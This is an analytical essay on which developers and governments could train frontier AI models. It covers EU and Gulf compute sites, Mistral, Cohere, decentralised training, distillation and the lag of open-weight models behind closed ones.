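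A gigafactory also has to serve many users. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, the rules require an equal split between training models and running them. Half of a large site would be 50,000 H100e, enough for 10^26 FLOP in eleven weeks. If one developer got the whole training half, Europe could train a model as large as many of Anthropic's 2026 models about three years later.

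No developer has an obvious claim to it. Industry experts quoted by Fakti.bg doubt that many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Bidders must have built and operated an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts, but the selection criteria presented in June don't require them to have trained a model. A consortium may also take an international hyperscaler as its main customer, so a publicly funded site could do much of its work for an American company.

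### Hosting chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has got much further with construction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The state-backed company G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners. In October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. At 2,700 watts per Grace Blackwell chip, that is enough to power about 74,000 chips, or three-quarters of Astra's cluster.

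But OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, so it adds to the capacity of an existing frontier developer. The UAE also trains its own models. Its Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of 10^26.

War has made it less certain that the rest of the campus will be built as planned. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and that the government is now reworking the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller, better-protected sites. Smaller sites are harder to attack, but they make a single large training run more difficult.

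Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain has also mainly hosted computing for others so far. It aims to have 1.7 GW of data centres in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030. Its latest order from Nvidia is for up to 84 MW, or 5% of the 2027 target, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW of that. The first batch of 6,000 chips would take about eight and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the longest training run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Humain needs American approval to import the chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

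Humain has better prospects of training a large model than this order suggests. It already develops an Arabic model, ALLaM, and in November the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Aramco is one of the twelve developers in Epoch's mid-2025 list with a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Aramco could afford a frontier programme, but Humain plans to attract lenders by signing up tenants first, which commits much of the computing before its own researchers can use it.

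### A shared international laboratory

Several countries could fund one laboratory together, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" and estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Anthropic would spend about as much on research and training in three years at its early-2026 rate, so the budget was realistic for a competitive laboratory, at least at the start of 2026.

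In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would not have to outspend OpenAI or Google, because those companies would have to stop developing such systems. But the United States and China would have to agree to the plan and enforce it against their own companies.

A laboratory without those two countries would still have to compete for chips and researchers. Switzerland offers some evidence that public institutions can do the technical work. In 2025, its universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of 10^26.

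Agreeing on a budget and a location may be harder. The EU countries have needed repeated extensions just to arrange money for data centres that will mostly be on their own territory. With a single laboratory, most of the jobs and equipment would be in one country, and the others would be asked to help pay for it.

### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's leading developer. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in a round led by Samsung that valued it at €21 billion, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises 3 billion, Samsung leads round*. The money raised would pay for three and a half months of research and training at the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026. Howcroft and Landauro report that Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, an amount Anthropic earned every five or six days in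 the third quarter.

Mistral's computing is closer to what a frontier run needs than its revenue suggests. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* describes a site near Paris with 13,800 GB300 chips and 44 megawatts, due to open in 2026. The chips amount to

13,800 × 2.5 = 34,500 H100e

Using the whole site, Mistral could perform 10^26 FLOP in just under four months. Mistral said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, so the new site would give it more than eleven times as much computing power. It also plans to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. At the same efficiency, that would power about 157,000 H100e, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run and a serious research programme at the same time.

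But Mistral is selling much of its future computing. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large European customers, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, have bought capacity for several years ahead. Microsoft has also agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure in Europe. These contracts help Mistral borrow and build, but they leave it, like SpaceX, choosing between renting out its chips and training with them.

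Cohere, based in Toronto, has less money. It raised $500 million in August 2025, which would last about two weeks at Anthropic's rate of spending. The Canadian government has promised up to C$240 million towards its computing. Like the American start-up Arcee, Cohere has struggled to find reliable suppliers of chips.

Mistral and Cohere can run a business selling models well behind the frontier. Mistral's customers can download its models and adapt them on their own servers. Cohere designed Command A, a 2025 model with 111 billion parameters, to run on just two H100s. A bank that won't send its records to another company's data centre may prefer such a model to a better one that it can't run itself. Germany's Aleph Alpha has gone further and concentrates on governments and regulated industries, according to Euronews (2026).

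This is sensible for companies of their size, but it gives them less reason to train a very large model. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory in total, which limits how many parameters Cohere can use, no matter how much it spends on training.

### Training over the internet

A group without a data centre could try to combine thousands of computers belonging to different people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats this separately from a large company linking its own data centres. The company can lay fast dedicated fibre between its sites, while volunteers have to use ordinary internet connections.

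That makes it hard to exchange updates after every batch, which chips in a data centre do several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long one exchange would take at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

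The factor of two covers sending and receiving. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so one exchange at 32 bits per parameter takes about eight days. Training needs roughly 235,000 exchanges, which would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each computer or small cluster trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 batches. It then sends only the total change in its parameters, and the network combines the changes from all participants into a new shared model. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with a small loss in model quality.

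Developers can also compress what they send. Using 4 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the traffic by a factor of eight, and sending only the most important quarter of the changes cuts it by another factor of four. In the DeepSeek example, the three savings together reduce the communication time from 5,000 years to about four months, though nobody has shown that they work together on a model that large.

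DiLoCo also gets less efficient as more participants join. Going from one to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Home computers also can't hold a full copy of a large model. Pluralis, a company that develops methods for training over the internet, gives each participant only some of the model's layers and compresses the data sent between participants up to 100-fold. In reinforcement learning, participants can avoid much of the waiting by generating attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the next one downloads.

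### How large the internet runs have been

The best-known run produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters from the American company Prime Intellect. Training it on a trillion tokens took 6×10^22 FLOP. Participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so communication took less than a sixth of the run. Epoch estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

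As of December 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet, which also included runs by Pluralis and Nous Research, used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much compute as the largest of these. The largest active network that Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about a 300th of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. Prime Intellect trained its larger follow-up model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

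Training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would need an enormous number of chips.

Epoch uses two earlier networks to estimate how much today's networks for training over the internet could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could perform about 3×10^27 FLOP in the same time. Epoch concludes from these cases that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

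The upper figure seems much too optimistic for the next few years. Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines, and the owner of an H100 can already earn about $2.70 an hour by renting it out. Epoch's argument also relies partly on idle chips, which became scarcer during 2026.

### What it would take

To train a frontier model, a government would have to do more than buy chips. It would have to let one team use a cluster at least as large as Astra's, pay for several years of experiments, and accept that other users would get less computing time. It would also need researchers who have trained such models before, which probably means buying or backing an existing developer. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could reserve more of their sites for their own models, but only as long as the United States keeps approving chip exports to them.

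Mistral has the best chance of training a model above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. To do so, it would need to open its planned sites on time and keep perhaps half of their computing power for itself. To compete with the best models, it would also have to match the leaders' algorithms on a much smaller research budget, or find a backer willing to multiply that budget several times.

A network training over the internet would need either a way to pay participants or a much more efficient training method. At $2.70 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million in a single data centre. If spreading the run over 10,000 participants took six times as much compute, it would cost $1.5 billion, which is more than enough to rent a cluster instead.

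## How developers with less compute keep up

Developers that can't match the leaders' computing, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, have to get more out of each operation. Suppose a model's capability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute must be ten times as efficient as its rival to build an equally good model at the same time. If a new method makes both companies three times as efficient, the smaller developer still has to make up a tenfold gap.

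Building an equally good model later is much easier. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for leaders and followers alike. The follower's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so it reaches the leader's present level in

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

By then the leader has advanced by the same amount. A follower with a tenth of the compute and no special advantage can therefore stay ten months behind indefinitely. To get closer, it needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined three possibilities: better algorithms, copied ideas and training on the leaders' models.

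### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and fit a line. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which came out five years earlier and took about as much training compute. The newer model did far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

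Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, one of them from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an AI safety institute, gives 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. That analysis included post-training and tracked the model that used the least compute at each capability level, so it measures how little compute a follower needs to match an existing model. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At tenfold progress a year, the lag in the example shrinks from ten months to seven.

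Some of these gains appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of individual innovations on small models explained less than a factor of 10, and innovations from other papers added less than another factor of 10.

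Most of the remaining efficiency gains depended on scale. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3×10^16. Between those two points, a developer with ten times the compute gained about 2.6 times as much from the switch. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, so the exact size of the effect in frontier runs is uncertain.

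If the pattern holds, though, the leader gains more from the same idea, and a follower that can run only small tests may discard the idea altogether. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a made-up example in which a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

Small teams can still find plenty of improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts the labour cost of each 1% speedup at about $2,500. But anyone, including the leading developers, can read the winning code and the methods DeepSeek has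 published for cheaper text generation and reinforcement learning.

Ho doubts that followers will find new algorithms faster than the leaders do. A shortage of compute pushes followers to take risks on efficient designs, but the leaders can run more experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google introduced transformers and OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and neither company was short of chips.

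### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3 model seemed to contradict all this. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said that training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is credible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3×10^24 FLOP. To finish in the 2.66 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining, the chips would have had to run at about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed, or about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

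But that figure covers only the final run, at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose outputs helped to train V3. If the final run was 10–23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full computing bill was roughly $25–58 million. DeepSeek also needed 2,048 chips before it could start, which would cost about $119 million at $58,000 each, the price of an H100 with its share of the network.

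The fair comparison is with another final training run, such as GPT-4's, which cost about $40 million. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If efficiency tripled each year, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $5.9 million by then. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat this trend somewhat, but not drastically.

### Copying ideas

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found that R1 was still 12 points behind on a combined score across several reasoning benchmarks. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4×10^25 for o1.

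OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked, but it had shown that the approach was worth pursuing. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. The team's model scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

Copying helps leaders as well as followers. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, far faster than DeepSeek did. Leaders also read open-weight developers' papers, and researchers move between companies in both directions. A follower that learns a secret on release day still needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

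I would give copying more weight than Ho does, because the company in front has less to learn from the one behind.

 

An engineer at Moonshot told Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about open models, that building a good model costs less when a company is only trying to catch up. But the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai showed that followers still have to do most of the research.

The leaders are also becoming more careful about what they reveal. When METR studied how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating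 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This favours followers, because the leader has no stronger public model to learn from.

DeepSeek tested the method by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. These were the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

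| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples contained about 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32B model takes about 7.7×10^20 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of R1's estimated training compute. That figure excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on AIME, so the savings depend heavily on the test.

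Ho thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but the smaller model does much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require factual knowledge.

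In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's 150,000 included requests to write out reasoning step by step, grade answers, and rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship.

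Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls and argued that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Other evidence is thin. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

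If Anthropic's numbers are right, MiniMax gained a lot of material. Ho assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, so 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.5 billion.

A developer that distills a rival's model still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert argues in *Open models recap* that distillation matters less as this stage grows. Training on a rival's reasoning can give a model a good start, but learning to work through long tasks then takes millions of attempts, tasks of the right difficulty and software to check the results.

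The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues the opposite, because a follower can use the leader's model to grade those attempts. DeepSeek apparently had Claude grade some. But Lambert recalls that a large run at Thinking Machines involved 20 to 40 million attempts, and grading them all with a leading model would be slow and extremely expensive. Even if DeepSeek had used each of its 150,000 exchanges to grade one attempt, it would have graded less than 1% of the attempts in such a run.

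Lambert adds that researchers have repeatedly failed to get better results simply by switching to a stronger teacher. His co-host Florian Brand, of Prime Intellect, points out that if distillation were enough, any developer could catch up with the best Chinese models by training on their outputs.

### Does a tenfold gap close?

In April 2026, Ho concluded that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, but the three mechanisms together probably don't close it. If distillation made the follower three times as efficient, its lag in the example would fall from ten months to about five. Ho called the evidence limited and did not rule out a breakthrough that would let a follower overtake the leader.

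The Chinese models released over the next few months were stronger than one might expect from this argument. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark. Lambert had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, but said in July that it seemed to be shrinking.

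Benchmarks probably overstate how capable these models are, since developers can build training tasks that closely resemble public tests. SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for its daily work. Brand found Kimi K3's code simple and readable, but OpenAI's Codex then found unusual cases that Kimi K3 had missed. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers have much more compute than they did a year earlier, through smuggling, chips rented abroad and domestic production. These developers also have fewer customers to serve, and their teams concentrate on a single model. Brand adds that they have started to buy more training data from outside companies, perhaps at a discount because they buy it later than the leading developers do.

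The gap in final runs may also be much smaller than tenfold. By the estimate in the chapter on China, pretraining Kimi K3 took about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 in total, or at most about four times as much. Ho's tenfold gap is in total spending on computing, on which Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with a smaller budget can concentrate it on one large run and let others pay for much of the exploration.

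Kimi K3 is therefore consistent with Ho's arithmetic, but it suggests that a tenfold gap in budgets is less of a handicap than it sounds, as long as the leading developers keep releasing models that others can study.

### What could widen the gap

AI that speeds up AI research would help the leading developers most if they could run more of it, or better versions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers giving the agents more suitable tasks.

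The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A follower with 200 researchers would pay $120 million for the same usage over 250 working days, close to MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget of $141 million. The follower could use cheaper open-weight models, but they would be less capable.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If 70% of the compute with agents is as good as all of it without them, agents are worth about as much as 43% more compute. That advantage is useful but far less than tenfold, and followers can use agents too.

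The effect may be growing. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may have had the same speedup a year later. METR had access to internal data that could help settle this, but Anthropic removed the part that contains much of it.

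*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

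LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. That fits OpenAI's own account. A sevenfold acceleration in loss also hasn't produced anything like a sevenfold acceleration in capability. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's longer trend.

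The evidence for a lasting advantage is therefore still weak, but even a modest advantage would add up quickly. If AI research assistants raised a leader's yearly efficiency gain from threefold to ninefold while followers stayed at threefold, a tenfold gap in effective compute would become thirtyfold within a year. Compute for experiments would also matter more, because agents can produce ideas faster than a small developer can test them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as others ease.

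Leaders can also widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, because followers can't distil those models or use them for their own research. METR found that Anthropic was using three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. Employees using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal guesses, but they suggest that the best models for assisting research are already unavailable to outsiders.

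Brand expects access to narrow further, as it did when Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities. However, withholding new models would deprive OpenAI and Anthropic of revenue they need to pay for their computing, and developers with less compute can learn from every model the two companies sell.

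## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so these models give outsiders their best view of how far followers trail the leaders. The developer of a closed model sells access but keeps the parameters secret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed one on 3 December. Other figures from 2026 range from about two to ten months.

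### From points to months

Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. To turn the 31 points into time, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first scored at least 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier:

lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the open model's score

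The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag on that date was 52 days.

Dividing the gap by the speed of progress gives a rougher answer. In the first five months of 2026, open models were on average 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose top score rises by about 14 points a year:

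8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Both methods measure how long ago closed models performed as well as today's best open model, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. Suppose open and closed models each gain 14 points a year, and open ones are 7 points, or six months, behind. If a company then releases a closed model 14 points better than the last, the best open model still matches the closed models of six months ago, so the measured lag doesn't change. But open developers now have 21 points to make up, which will take 18 months at the same pace.

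In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an open model from June matched a closed one from February on some tests, but warned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

### The main measurements

Most of the detailed measurements come from Epoch AI, from the US government's AI testing centre (CAISI, 2026), and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AISI. Epoch AI lists its newer results in *Open-weight models*.

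| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| | | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
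| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

For its 2025 figure, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to reach each level of the ECI after closed ones. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. At times there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

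The 2026 figure uses a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would have made the lag six months instead of four. Because the result depends this much on the method, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models lost ground.

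CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from exam research, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

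The analysis covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and used several score thresholds for each, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. The roughly 110 gaps were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. Some important models had not been tested on every benchmark, so the researchers had to judge which gaps to count, and they left most of those judgements to Claude Opus 4.7.

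In the British tests of hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking skills seems to have shortened.

### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek V4 compared best with Opus 4.6 on public tests. In CAISI's own runs, it scored 90% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6.

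Public test questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train on close imitations of them. Epoch AI suspects that open developers do more of this than closed ones. Lambert (2026) agrees in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to appear close behind the Americans, but considers their models genuinely strong.

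Private tests are not always fully private. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and testers have sent private reasoning puzzles to closed models over the internet. If this raised closed models' scores, the lag of 8–10 months measured on private tests overstates the true lag.

CAISI's result also depends on its mix of subjects. It gives each of its five fields equal weight, so hacking, one of V4's weakest, counts for a fifth of the total. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap between American and Chinese models has been widening in CAISI's data but roughly constant in Artificial Analysis's index, and suggests that a US government agency may have a political agenda. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked tests to make V4 look bad. It could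 still have preferred subjects in which American models are strong.

Some of the difference may come from how testers run open models. To keep private questions away from the developer, they often use another company's servers, where faulty software can make a model perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running V4 on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions. Bad hosting is therefore unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month gap, though it may explain part of the gap in other private tests.

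All these figures compare open models with closed models already on sale, so they understate how far open models trail the best models that exist. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind what Anthropic sold, but if Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind what Anthropic could do.

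The measurements suggest that open models trail closed ones by roughly three to six months on popular public tests and six to ten months on tasks their developers could not prepare for. The second range is the better guide to general ability.

The lag is longer still for anyone running a model on modest hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On Artificial Analysis's main index in September, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leader, the best that fitted on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fitted on one chip was 23 points behind.

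### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the model had caught up with systems that had been America's most advanced weeks earlier.

In early results on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text, and its price was 40% lower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) collects further results, most of them from developers' own tests. K3 scored 88.3 against Sol's 88.8 on command-line tasks, and 81.2 against Fable 5's 86.6 on real software repairs.
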